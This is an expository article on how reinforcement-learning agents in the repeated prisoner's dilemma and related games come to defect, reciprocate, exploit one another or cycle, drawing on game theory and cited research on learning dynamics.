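# How training leads learning agents to exploit or to reciprocate

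## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, policies and learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Much of the theory assumes that the agent's environment stays the same while it learns. This assumption fails when a second agent learns in the same environment, because each agent is part of the other's environment, and every adjustment by one changes what the other should learn. The consequences are most serious in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does so. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two countries that would each like the other to limit its carbon emissions but would each rather keep emitting. Learning agents in such games have ended in mutual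 defection, one-sided exploitation or steady cooperation. The rules of the game permit all three outcomes, so the explanation has to come largely from how the agents learn.

The usual laboratory for the question is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave the four outcomes these payoffs (Player 1's first):

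| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets −2 instead of the −1 each would get if both cooperated.

The table above is a donation game with 2 subtracted from every payoff, which doesn't change either player's preferences. In the donation game, players who cooperate give the other player a benefit b = 2 at a cost to themselves of c = 1, and players who defect do nothing. Before the subtraction, two cooperators therefore net 1 each, two defectors 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. The game has a property that *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes as "equal gains from switching", which means that payoffs over many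 rounds depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on when. If Player 1 cooperates in a share x of the rounds and Player 2 in a share y, Player 1 averages −2 + 2y − x per round in the table's payoffs.

Strategy depends on the ratio c/b, which is 1/2 here. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use b = 1 and c = 1/2, which is the same game at half the scale. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), a study of language model agents, counts years in prison: one each for mutual cooperation, three each for mutual defection, none for a lone defector and five for a lone cooperator. The order of preference is the same, but cooperating adds one year to a player's sentence if the other cooperates and two if the other defects, so the game does not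 reduce to a single ratio c/b. Payoffs quoted without comment are on the table's scale, and results from other games are given with their own payoffs.

### Policies with one round of memory

When the game is repeated, each player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. A policy is a rule with adjustable parameters that gives the probability of each action after each history. Histories grow without limit, so Foerster and colleagues let their agents see only the previous round. They justify this with a proof by William Press and Freeman Dyson that a player with a good one-round policy can in effect force the whole game to be played with one round of memory.

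Such a memory-one policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible result of the round before. With C for cooperation, D for defection and the player's own move written first, some well-known policies look like this:

| Policy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
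| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it cooperates after a defection with probability q. Neither policy depends on the player's own last move, so the numbers in their rows repeat. Such policies are called reactive, and *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) describes them with only three numbers: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0).

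Generosity helps because players sometimes defect by mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other player retaliates, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They then keep swapping roles indefinitely, and each averages −1.5 per round instead of −1. If both players occasionally forgive a defection, one of them eventually cooperates instead of retaliating, and mutual cooperation resumes.

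Too much forgiveness makes defection profitable. Wolfe and Plotkin use the term degree of reciprocity for the probability that a player cooperates after the other cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after the other defects. Tit-for-tat has a degree of 1, its generous form 1 − q, and the two unconditional policies 0. Against a player with degree r, cooperating one more time loses c and brings back r times b on average, so it is worthwhile only when r exceeds c/b. With the payoffs used here, r must be above 1/2, so a generous player can forgive at most half of all defections without making defection profitable. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, give the same bound, q ≤ 1 − c/b, as the condition for a reactive policy that never defects first to sustain full cooperation in equilibrium.

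### What the game allows

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Whether a pair of tit-for-tat players is a Nash equilibrium depends on how much they value later rounds. The standard way to represent this is with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, where a reward t rounds ahead is worth γ^t times its face value. γ can also be the probability that the game continues after each round, in which case γ = 0.96 means the game lasts 25 rounds on average.

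A player who cooperates against tit-for-tat gives up 1 in the present round but makes the other player cooperate instead of defect in the next, which is worth 2, discounted to 2γ. The choice has no direct effect on the other player after that, because tit-for-tat's move depends only on the previous round. Cooperating is therefore the better choice in every round if 2γ exceeds 1, and the player is indifferent at γ = 1/2. Foerster and colleagues deliberately set γ high, at 0.96, because cooperation needs a long horizon. A single defection then gains 1 now and loses a discounted 1.92 in the next round. Over the whole game, the discounted total against tit-for-tat is −25 for steady cooperation, about −37 for alternating between defection and cooperation, and −48 for steady defection.

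So cooperation is comfortably an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.96. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor, because cooperating against a player who always defects lowers the payoff from −2 to −3 and doesn't change what that player does afterwards.

The first of these is disputed. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium because neither gains by switching, which is all the definition requires. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, deny this on the ground that the best reply to tit-for-tat is unconditional cooperation. But against tit-for-tat, both strategies produce the same moves and earn exactly as much. Their objection does have force against subgame perfection, a stricter notion under which the strategies must also be best replies after a slip. After a slip, a tit-for-tat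 player would rather forgive than start the endless alternation described above.

These two equilibria are far from the only ones. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out a version of the folk theorem in which, if the players discount the future little enough, every achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax value is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. A player's minimax value is the level to which the other can hold its payoff down. In this game it is −2, since a player can always answer defection with defection. In the proof, the players follow a pattern that yields the desired payoffs, and they punish any departure by holding the player who departed to its minimax value forever. If the players are patient enough, no momentary gain is worth that punishment.

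The theorem covers unequal arrangements as well as fair ones. Suppose Player 1 defects in every fourth round, Player 2 always cooperates, and any deviation by either player leads to permanent defection. Player 1 averages −0.75, which is better than mutual cooperation, and Player 2 averages −1.5. This arrangement is an equilibrium at γ = 0.96. Even in a round when Player 1 defects, continuing to cooperate is worth about −38 to Player 2, while refusing is worth −50. (Counting rounds takes more memory than a memory-one policy has, but the theorem doesn't limit memory.) Equilibrium analysis therefore doesn't determine whether the outcome will be mutual defection, reciprocity or one of many unequal arrangements, as Wolfe and Plotkin stress.

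All this assumes a game without a known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that if the players know when the game ends, defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Some experiments do use short games. Aghajohari and colleagues, for instance, train agents on six undiscounted rounds, where a partner able to search ahead can defect in the last round because the other agent has no chance to retaliate.

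### How the agents learn

Most of the agents in this field learn by policy gradient, that is, by small parameter changes in the direction that most raises an agent's own expected reward. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two policies and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the total discounted reward that Agent 1 can expect when the two meet. Its update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇ takes the slope with respect to θ₁ only and α sets the size of the step. With five probabilities per player, Foerster and colleagues can compute the slope exactly. In larger games the agent has to estimate it from play. It plays a batch of episodes (4,000 at a time in their experiments), compares the reward that followed each action with a baseline for that situation, and makes actions that did better than the baseline more probable and the rest less so.

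An agent that uses only this update is a naive learner. It improves its own reward while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. This is sensible when the other agent really is fixed. For example, a naive learner facing an unchanging tit-for-tat player has good reason to move towards cooperation, because cooperating more brings more in return. But θ₂ usually changes as well. Each agent computes its step as though the other will stay the same, and neither accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other learns. Pairs of naive learners in this game mostly end up defecting, although tit-for-tat is available to them and would give both a higher reward.

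Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. The term covers two procedures with very different results. In selfish self-play, each copy learns from its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment, so the two copies act as naive learners playing each other. In the other procedure, the update runs through both copies at once and changes the policy on both sides. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this second procedure is equivalent to training on the sum of the two rewards, because a policy that plays both sides earns the same return on each, and any change that raises that return also raises the total.

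Lerer and Peysakhovich compared selfish training with training on summed rewards in Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Agents trained on their own reward learned to grab every coin. Agents trained on the sum learned to pick up only their own colour, but they kept doing so even with partners who took coins of the agents' colour. Cooperation between copies trained on a common reward is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will treat a partner with separate interests.

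The policies at which training settles can differ from the game's equilibria. A rest point is a set of policies that the learning rule leaves unchanged. For gradient learners, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, define it as a joint strategy at which the slope of each player's objective in its own parameters is zero. In the smooth games they study, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, but a rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium. They construct games in which learners settle where at least one player could still gain by deviating, and show that in other games gradient learners almost surely avoid some of the equilibria.

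Whether a pair of policies is a rest point of training depends on the learning rule as well as on the payoffs. If two agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate with certainty after every history, either would gain by defecting, but neither ever tries it, so an update estimated from play leaves both policies unchanged. Training is unlikely to finish at this rest point, because the slightest chance of a defection would move the agents away from it.

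### Telling exploitation from reciprocity

An agent exploits another when its own payoff is higher than under mutual cooperation and the other's is lower. One can test whether an agent tends to do this by fixing its policy and pairing it with three partners: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one trained to maximize its own payoff against this agent. A reciprocating agent cooperates with the cooperator, stops cooperating with the defector, and gives the trained partner an incentive to cooperate. The table lists long-run average payoffs, the agent's first, assuming the trained partner is patient and finds its best reply.

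| Agent's policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner trained against the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| Always defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | −1, −1 | −2.33, −1.33 | −1, −1 |

In richer games no single move counts as "defect", so researchers compare rewards instead. Lerer and Peysakhovich score an agent's safety as what it earns against a defector minus what a defector would earn in its place. They score its incentive to cooperate as what a partner earns by cooperating with the agent minus what the partner earns by defecting. Their own agent, a version of tit-for-tat for complex games, switches to a defecting policy for a while when its partner has gained too much by deviating from cooperation. In Coins it scored −16 for safety, against −58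 for a pure cooperator, and +33 for incentive, against −41 for the pure cooperator and −58 for the pure defector. They also tried grim trigger, which punishes forever, as in the proof of the folk theorem. It scored almost the same as pure defection because it treated any deviation from the move it expected as a betrayal. So a strategy that supports cooperation in theory can fail when agents only approximate it.

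Some studies use only, or almost only, unconditional partners, which are easy to supply. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* scores language model agents by how often they defect on an unconditional cooperator and how often they cooperate with an unconditional defector, and adds a partner that moves at random. An agent can do well with such partners and still be exploited by a more sophisticated one. Aghajohari and colleagues found this in the Coin Game, their version of Coins, with agents trained by POLA, a method that anticipates a few steps of the other agent's learning. Against a constant defector, the POLA agents scored −0.03 and a pure cooperator scored −0.31, so the POLA agents clearly retaliated. Yet a partner that searched through simulated continuations of the game earned more against them by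 defecting some of the time than it could have by always cooperating. The same search led to full cooperation against agents trained by the researchers' own method, even though those agents retaliated less strongly, scoring −0.11 against the constant defector.

A trained partner's cooperation alone does not show whether an agent reciprocates or exploits, because extortion, a conditional strategy that keeps the larger share of the gains, also makes cooperation the partner's best reply. Telling the two apart requires looking at both players' payoffs.

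The trained partner can also be a learner that starts from scratch. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that new learners came to exploit a fixed pure cooperator but learned to cooperate with their tit-for-tat agent, and both sides earned more as a result. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) likewise froze an agent trained by their method and reported that it led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

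However, a negative result from this kind of test is only as reliable as the learner. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat their test in a modified game of Pong, where the learning algorithm was unstable. The same problem arises in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), which trains new agents against fixed ones that adapt to their partner within an episode. A new agent trained with A2C, a common policy gradient method, extracted more from its fixed opponent than an agent trained with a second algorithm, PPI, did from its fixed opponent. Either the PPI-trained opponent was harder to exploit or A2C had found a better way of exploiting, and the paper does not rule out either explanation.

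## Why independent gradient learners usually end in mutual defection

A naive learner has good reason to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player, but seldom with another naive learner when both start with random policies. Wolfe and Plotkin explain this by deriving the gradient for reactive policies. Let p be the probability that a player cooperates after the other player cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates after the other defects. The player's degree of reciprocity is r = p − q. Wolfe and Plotkin use average payoffs over an endless game, so the first round can be ignored.

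### The threshold in the gradient

Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which Players 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. In the donation game, Player 1 averages bx₂ − cx₁ per round. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with a probability r₂ higher after cooperation, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

π₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Player 1 controls only its own policy, and every change it makes works through x₁. The slopes that a naive learner follows are

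∂π₁/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c) · x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

∂π₁/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂).

The terms x₂ and 1 − x₂ appear because Player 1 uses p₁ only after Player 2 has cooperated and q₁ only after Player 2 has defected. The denominator accounts for feedback, since a change in how much one player cooperates changes how much the other does, which in turn affects the first. None of these terms can be negative, so both slopes have the same sign as br₂ − c. Player 1 therefore learns to cooperate more after either move if Player 2's reciprocity, r₂, is above c/b, and less if it is below.

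Player 1's own reciprocity, r₁, affects the size of its step but not whether it learns to cooperate more or less. What r₁ does determine is the direction in which Player 2 learns, and a naive learner's update has no term for that. (LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, adds such a term.)

Two examples with b = 2 and c = 1 show how much depends on reciprocity. In each, both players start with the same policy, and payoffs are on the same scale as before.

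| Both players start at | r | Share of rounds with cooperation | br − c | Slope for p and for q | Both players end near | Payoff, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, q = 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/2 | −0.6 | −0.31 | p = 0.43, q = 0 | −1.5 to −2 |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.1 | 0.8 | 1/2 | +0.6 | +0.83 | p = 1, q = 0.14 | −1.5 to −1 |

The two pairs start by cooperating equally often and earning the same, but learning takes them in opposite directions. When both players have the same policy, x is proportional to q and 1 − x is proportional to 1 − p, so the slopes make p change in proportion to q, and q in proportion to 1 − p. With small steps, this keeps (1 − p)² + q² constant, and the pair moves along an arc of a circle centred on tit-for-tat. The first pair moves down the arc until forgiveness reaches zero. Both players would still return cooperation 43% of the time, but neither ever cooperates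 first, so p has no effect on their payoffs and stops changing. The second pair moves up the arc to full cooperation and ends with a generous form of tit-for-tat.

Few random policies are reciprocal enough for the second outcome. If p and q are drawn uniformly from the unit square, the policies with r above 1/2 fill a triangle in the corner next to tit-for-tat, with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8. In a random pair, both players therefore have r above 1/2 with probability 1/64, and neither does with probability 49/64, or about 77%.

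In the remaining 22% of pairs, only one player, the reciprocal one, passes. Its partner learns to cooperate more, but the reciprocal player learns to cooperate less because its partner hardly punishes defection. Once the partner cooperates in more than half of all rounds, the reciprocal player's p falls faster than its q, so it becomes less reciprocal until the partner no longer has a reason to cooperate.

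### Naive learners in experiments

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners with exact gradients. Their discount factor of 0.96 slightly raises the threshold against a reactive partner, to c/(γb), or 0.52 in this game, because the partner responds one round later. The pairs finished with an average reward of −1.98 per round, barely above the −2 of mutual defection, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across runs.

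They also report that these agents played tit-for-tat in 20.8% of cases, but this percentage probably counts situations rather than runs. If a fifth of the runs had ended in tit-for-tat, the average reward would have been about −1.8. The reported mean of −1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.14, is what 49 defecting runs and one cooperating run would produce. Two players who always defect both move as tit-for-tat players would in one of the five possible situations, the one after mutual defection, which already gives 20%. When the agents estimated their gradients from play instead, the reward was again −1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.00, and the tit-for-tat figure was 20.0%.

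The difficulty was known long before these experiments. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action in each situation and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat player, but they struggled against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this partly to the partner's constant adaptation and partly to the lack of a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Agents did best when they could use a longer history, stored their estimates in a table instead of a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer.

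Q-learners don't follow the gradient above, and they end in mutual defection less consistently. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that Q-learners learn to cooperate under broad conditions. The drift towards defection is more typical of policy gradient methods, and it also appears in language models trained with those methods on social dilemmas.

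### Populations with different learning rates

The threshold applies to the partner's reciprocity, so having many partners can change the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents. Each agent played all the others and averaged the gradient over all its games, and all agents updated simultaneously. Cooperation probabilities stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, equivalent to a small rate of mistakes. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population came to defect. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat and cooperated in nearly every round.

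In both populations, forgiveness (q) collapses first. Against a random population, the average slopes for p and q are negative for every policy, so even a tit-for-tat player learns to cooperate less. Fast learners become defectors first, and as they do, the slope for p shrinks, because p matters only after a partner has cooperated. In a population of only defectors, q would fall 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners change much of their behavior at this later stage, so those that started with a high p lose their forgiveness but keep most of their reciprocity (p).

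In the second stage, every agent has reached the minimum q and only p still changes. Wolfe and Plotkin found that the distribution of p at this stage largely determines the outcome. The equal-rate population has the higher average p, but the varied population has the higher maximum. The most reciprocal agents have extra influence because two highly reciprocal players sustain long runs of cooperation, which makes 1 − r₁r₂ small and the slope large.

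To check that the second stage was decisive, the researchers swapped the learning rates there. The population that had arrived with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave all its agents the same sufficiently low rate. The population that had arrived with equal rates still ended in defection after they varied its rates. So varied rates help early, by preserving reciprocity through the collapse.

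They also prove conditions on the distribution of p that guarantee one outcome or the other. The equal-rate population met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The varied population began to forgive again before it met the condition for tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat part of the theorem assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, so the evidence for the varied population's recovery comes only from the simulation.

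In the third stage, the most reciprocal agents begin to forgive, and cooperating then increases the defectors' payoff. By step 5,800, every agent had the maximum p, and the average q was 0.41. In the fourth stage, q slowly approaches 1/2, where r equals c/b. At that point, a partner earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, so the gradient vanishes.

The agents approach generous tit-for-tat slowly because a few start to exploit the growing forgiveness, the others respond by forgiving less, and most of the exploiters then return to full reciprocity. One of the 2,500 agents was still exploiting the rest at step 25,000, but in a longer simulation with a smaller population it also moved almost all the way to generous tit-for-tat.

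Even at that end point, the population remains vulnerable to disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin started populations of 250 agents at generous tit-for-tat and slightly shifted the policies of a random fraction of them, running 500 simulations for each type of population. All agents returned to maximum p in every simulation when learning rates varied, but none ever did when rates were equal. They also prove that recovery is impossible if all agents shift together to one policy with r below c/b and share a moderate learning rate, because every partner is then below the threshold and everyone lowers both p and q. With varied rates, the agents' policies spread out again after one step, and the slow learners preserve reciprocity as before.

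Varied learning rates do not always lead to cooperation. At low ratios of benefit to cost, no amount of variation did, and at intermediate ratios only large variation did. In populations of ten, the same settings often produced cooperation in some runs and defection in others, while with 1,000 agents, runs with the same settings nearly always had the same outcome.

### Random encounters and random fluctuations

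Adding a little random noise to every update also rescued cooperation in populations with equal learning rates, but not in isolated pairs. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 1,000 noisy pairs from random starting policies, and by step 1,240, 98.9% of them had fallen below 5% cooperation. The other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation, which is close to the 1 in 64 pairs (about 1.6%) that would start with both players above the threshold. The pairs had less noise and a lower learning rate than the main populations, so having a single partner may not be the only reason most of them ended in defection.

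Changing partners can help naive learners cooperate even when they all learn at the same rate. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 naive learners with memory-one policies. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended slightly above 1, because only a few pairs learned to cooperate. When agents were instead paired at random before every learning step, the average payoff first fell, then rose to 3 as the whole population learned to cooperate.

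Cooperation declines early because most agents meet partners who reciprocate too weakly to reward it. A few agents remain close to tit-for-tat, and in a population they can influence many others. Once defection is common, these agents gain by becoming more cooperative and more forgiving, and agents who meet them learn to cooperate too. This recovery requires agents to start with varied strategies. McAvoy and colleagues point out that a population in which everyone always defects can't escape defection, however often partners change.

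It is not obvious why their population reaches cooperation with a single learning rate when the equal-rate population of 2,500 does not. McAvoy and colleagues also found cooperation when they solved an equation for an infinite population that uses only the average direction of learning, without the noise of random meetings. A likelier explanation than noise is how the two models treat probabilities that have reached zero. In the model with random pairs, an agent that never forgives can't forgive any less after meeting a defector, but it does forgive more after meeting a strongly reciprocal partner. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, agents average over all partners before they update, so many defectors can cancel out the influence of a few reciprocal players. The models also use different payoffs, and neither paper tests these explanations separately.

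Changing partners improves outcomes in some games but not others. In a prisoner's dilemma where taking turns at defecting pays more than mutual cooperation, large mixed populations learned to take turns, while most fixed pairs defected. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff, but mixed populations did not. Fixed partners can settle which of them gives way, but that arrangement is hard to keep consistent among strangers.

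Randomness can also help pairs that learn differently. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents using Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. In their setting, the only robustly cooperative outcome is for both agents to play win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating after mutual cooperation or mutual defection and defecting otherwise. At most 40–50% of starting points led there when the agents learned from exact averages, but chance fluctuations raised the share to over 80% when they learned from finite batches of experience. The researchers suggest that fluctuations move pairs away from the other outcomes more easily than from this one.

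That explanation would also account for the failure of the noisy gradient pairs. Win-stay, lose-shift depends on a player's own last move, so a reactive policy can't represent it, and noise can't lead the agents to it. The strategy would not have been stable in their game anyway. Barfuss and Meylahn set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, and show that when exploration is rare, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the discount factor exceeds T − 1, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. They set T to 1.25 and 1.5. On that scale, the game with b = 2 and c = 1 has T = 2, so the discount factor would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A player who defects once gains 1 and loses only one later round of mutual cooperation, which is worth less than 1 after discounting.

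### Lasting exploitation between identical learners

Both players do equally well under mutual defection and under mutual cooperation. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) shows that two naive learners with the same payoffs and learning rule can also settle into lasting exploitation. The learners have reactive policies and follow the gradient of their own average payoffs, except that each probability changes more slowly as it approaches 0 or 1.

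Whether exploitation can be stable depends on the payoffs R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Stable exploitation requires T − R > P − S, meaning that a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. In the game with b = 2 and c = 1, these gains are equal, so learning can lead only to full cooperation or full defection. With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the gains are 2 and 1, and a range of unequal outcomes becomes stable.

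The reason is that the threshold no longer has a fixed value. Player 1 has no incentive to change its behaviour when

r₂ = [x₂(T − R) + (1 − x₂)(P − S)] / [x₁(R − S) + (1 − x₁)(T − P)].

The numerator is the average cost of cooperating once more, and the denominator is the average value of getting the partner to cooperate once more. In the donation game, the cost is always c and the value is always b. Here the cost rises with the partner's cooperation, so an exploiter, whose partner cooperates often, has more to gain from defecting than the exploited player.

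In the most unequal stable outcome with these payoffs, the exploiter cooperates in 1/4 of the rounds and the other player in 2/3. The exploiter averages 3.25, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, while its partner averages about 1.17. The exploiter's policy is p = 0.375 and q = 0, and the exploited player's is p = 1 and q = 0.56. If the exploited player cooperates in one more round, it directly loses 1.25 on average and gains 0.375 × 3.33 = 1.25 from the exploiter's response, so it can't do better by cooperating more or less. The same is true of the exploiter, whose loss and gain are both 1.67. Both players punish defection to some degree, and the exploited player still does slightly better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

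Because the players are identical, the asymmetry must come from their starting policies. Fujimoto and Kaneko illustrate this with R raised to 3.25. Both players start at p = 0.9. Player 1 always starts at q = 0.1, while Player 2's starting forgiveness varies.

| Player 2's starting q | What happens during learning | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both players cooperate more and more | Full cooperation |
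| 0.25 | Player 2 becomes too forgiving, and Player 1 starts to defect | Player 1 exploits Player 2 |
| 0.65 | Player 1 exploits Player 2 until Player 2 punishes more | Full cooperation |
| 0.7 | Player 2 punishes so strongly that Player 1 cooperates almost regardless | Player 2 exploits Player 1 |

The player that starts closer to tit-for-tat can end up either exploiting the other or being exploited, and a change of 0.05 in one starting probability can turn cooperation into exploitation. The players don't tend to return to equality afterwards. The unequal outcomes form a continuous range, and after a small disturbance the players can settle at a slightly different degree of exploitation. Giving the two players different learning speeds doesn't change which of these outcomes are stable.

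A larger reward for mutual cooperation (R) makes exploitation less likely. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, more starting policies lead to full cooperation as R rises from its minimum of 2.5. Above R = 4, none of the unequal outcomes is stable.

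## When simultaneous learning cycles, diverges or misses an equilibrium

Most of the learners described so far settled into defection, cooperation or exploitation. In other games, gradient learners circle an equilibrium forever or move steadily away from it.

Gradient learning is reliable when there is only one objective. Theorists usually state the objective as a loss, which is a reward with its sign reversed. With small enough steps, every update lowers the loss, so the learner can never return to a point it has left. If the loss also grows without limit in every direction, the learner's parameters stay bounded. Letcher (2020) proves in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* that, under mild smoothness conditions, the learner must then converge to a rest point. This argument fails with two learners because a step that lowers one player's loss can raise the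 other's.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, give a minimal example. Player 1 controls x and has the loss xy, while Player 2 controls y and has the loss −xy. The slopes are y and −x, so a joint step of size a is

x ← x − ay,  y ← y + ax.

The new squared distance from the origin is (x − ay)² + (y + ax)² = (1 + a²)(x² + y²), so every step takes the players further from the origin, which is the only Nash equilibrium. At a = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of about 1.64.

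Smaller steps slow the players' drift away from the equilibrium at the origin but don't reverse it. One lap around the origin takes about 2π/a steps, during which the players' distance from it grows by 37% at a = 0.1 and by 3% at a = 0.01. Taking turns stops this growth. If Player 2 waits for Player 1's new x before updating, the quantity x² + y² − axy never changes, so the players follow an ellipse around the equilibrium and never reach it.

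### Cross-derivatives and stable fixed points

This is a differentiable game, because both players' losses are smooth functions of all the parameters. Letcher and colleagues analyse such games with a matrix H of second derivatives. Each row of H corresponds to one parameter. It gives the rate at which the slope of that player's loss with respect to that parameter changes as each parameter in the game changes. The entries that link one player's parameters to another's are the cross-derivatives.

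The eigenvalues of H at a rest point describe how naive learners behave near it. A positive real part means small displacements shrink if the steps are small enough, a negative real part means they grow, and an imaginary part means rotation.

| Losses of Players 1 and 2 | Rows of H at the origin | Eigenvalues | Naive learners near the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² for both | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2, 2 | Converge |
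| xy and −xy | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | i, −i | Spiral outwards |
| xy for both | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1, −1 | Escape with x and y of opposite sign |

When everyone shares one loss, H is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues, so rotation requires losses that differ.

The last game in the table shows why reaching a Nash equilibrium is not always a good aim. The origin is an equilibrium because, while y is 0, Player 1's loss is 0 whatever x is, and the same holds for Player 2 while x is 0. But at x = 10 and y = −10 both players have a loss of −100, and their losses can keep falling without limit. Each step of naive learning multiplies x − y by 1 + a and x + y by 1 − a, so the learners move toward these lower losses unless they start with x exactly equal to y, in which case they approach the origin.

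Letcher and colleagues therefore propose stable fixed points as the target. These are rest points where uᵀHu is at least 0 for every displacement u, so that, to a first approximation, the slopes never push the players outwards. The origin fails this test when both losses are xy. It passes when the losses are xy and −xy, because the push there is exactly sideways, but finite steps turn a sideways push into an outward spiral. A stable fixed point can thus be worth reaching and still be out of reach for naive learners. (LOLA, which anticipates the other player's next step, damps this spiral.)

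Matching pennies is the spiralling game with limits on x and y. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, the first player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), a product of two numbers between −1 and 1. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners on the repeated version, with memory-one policies and a discount factor of 0.9. With exact gradients, Nash play occurred 0% of the time. The average reward was 0, because one player's gain is the other's loss, but the standard deviation was 0.37. A player who averages 0.37 wins more than two thirds of the rounds. Most policies had become nearly deterministic, which made them easy to exploit and kept training unstable. When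 the agents estimated their gradients from play, Nash play occurred 13.2% of the time and the standard deviation was 0.19.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better learning rules can fix these failures in these particular games, but several theorems show that no rule of a certain kind can fix them in all games. The theorems cover quite different kinds of rules.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Naive learning is uncoupled. They prove that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with exactly one equilibrium. The proof does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

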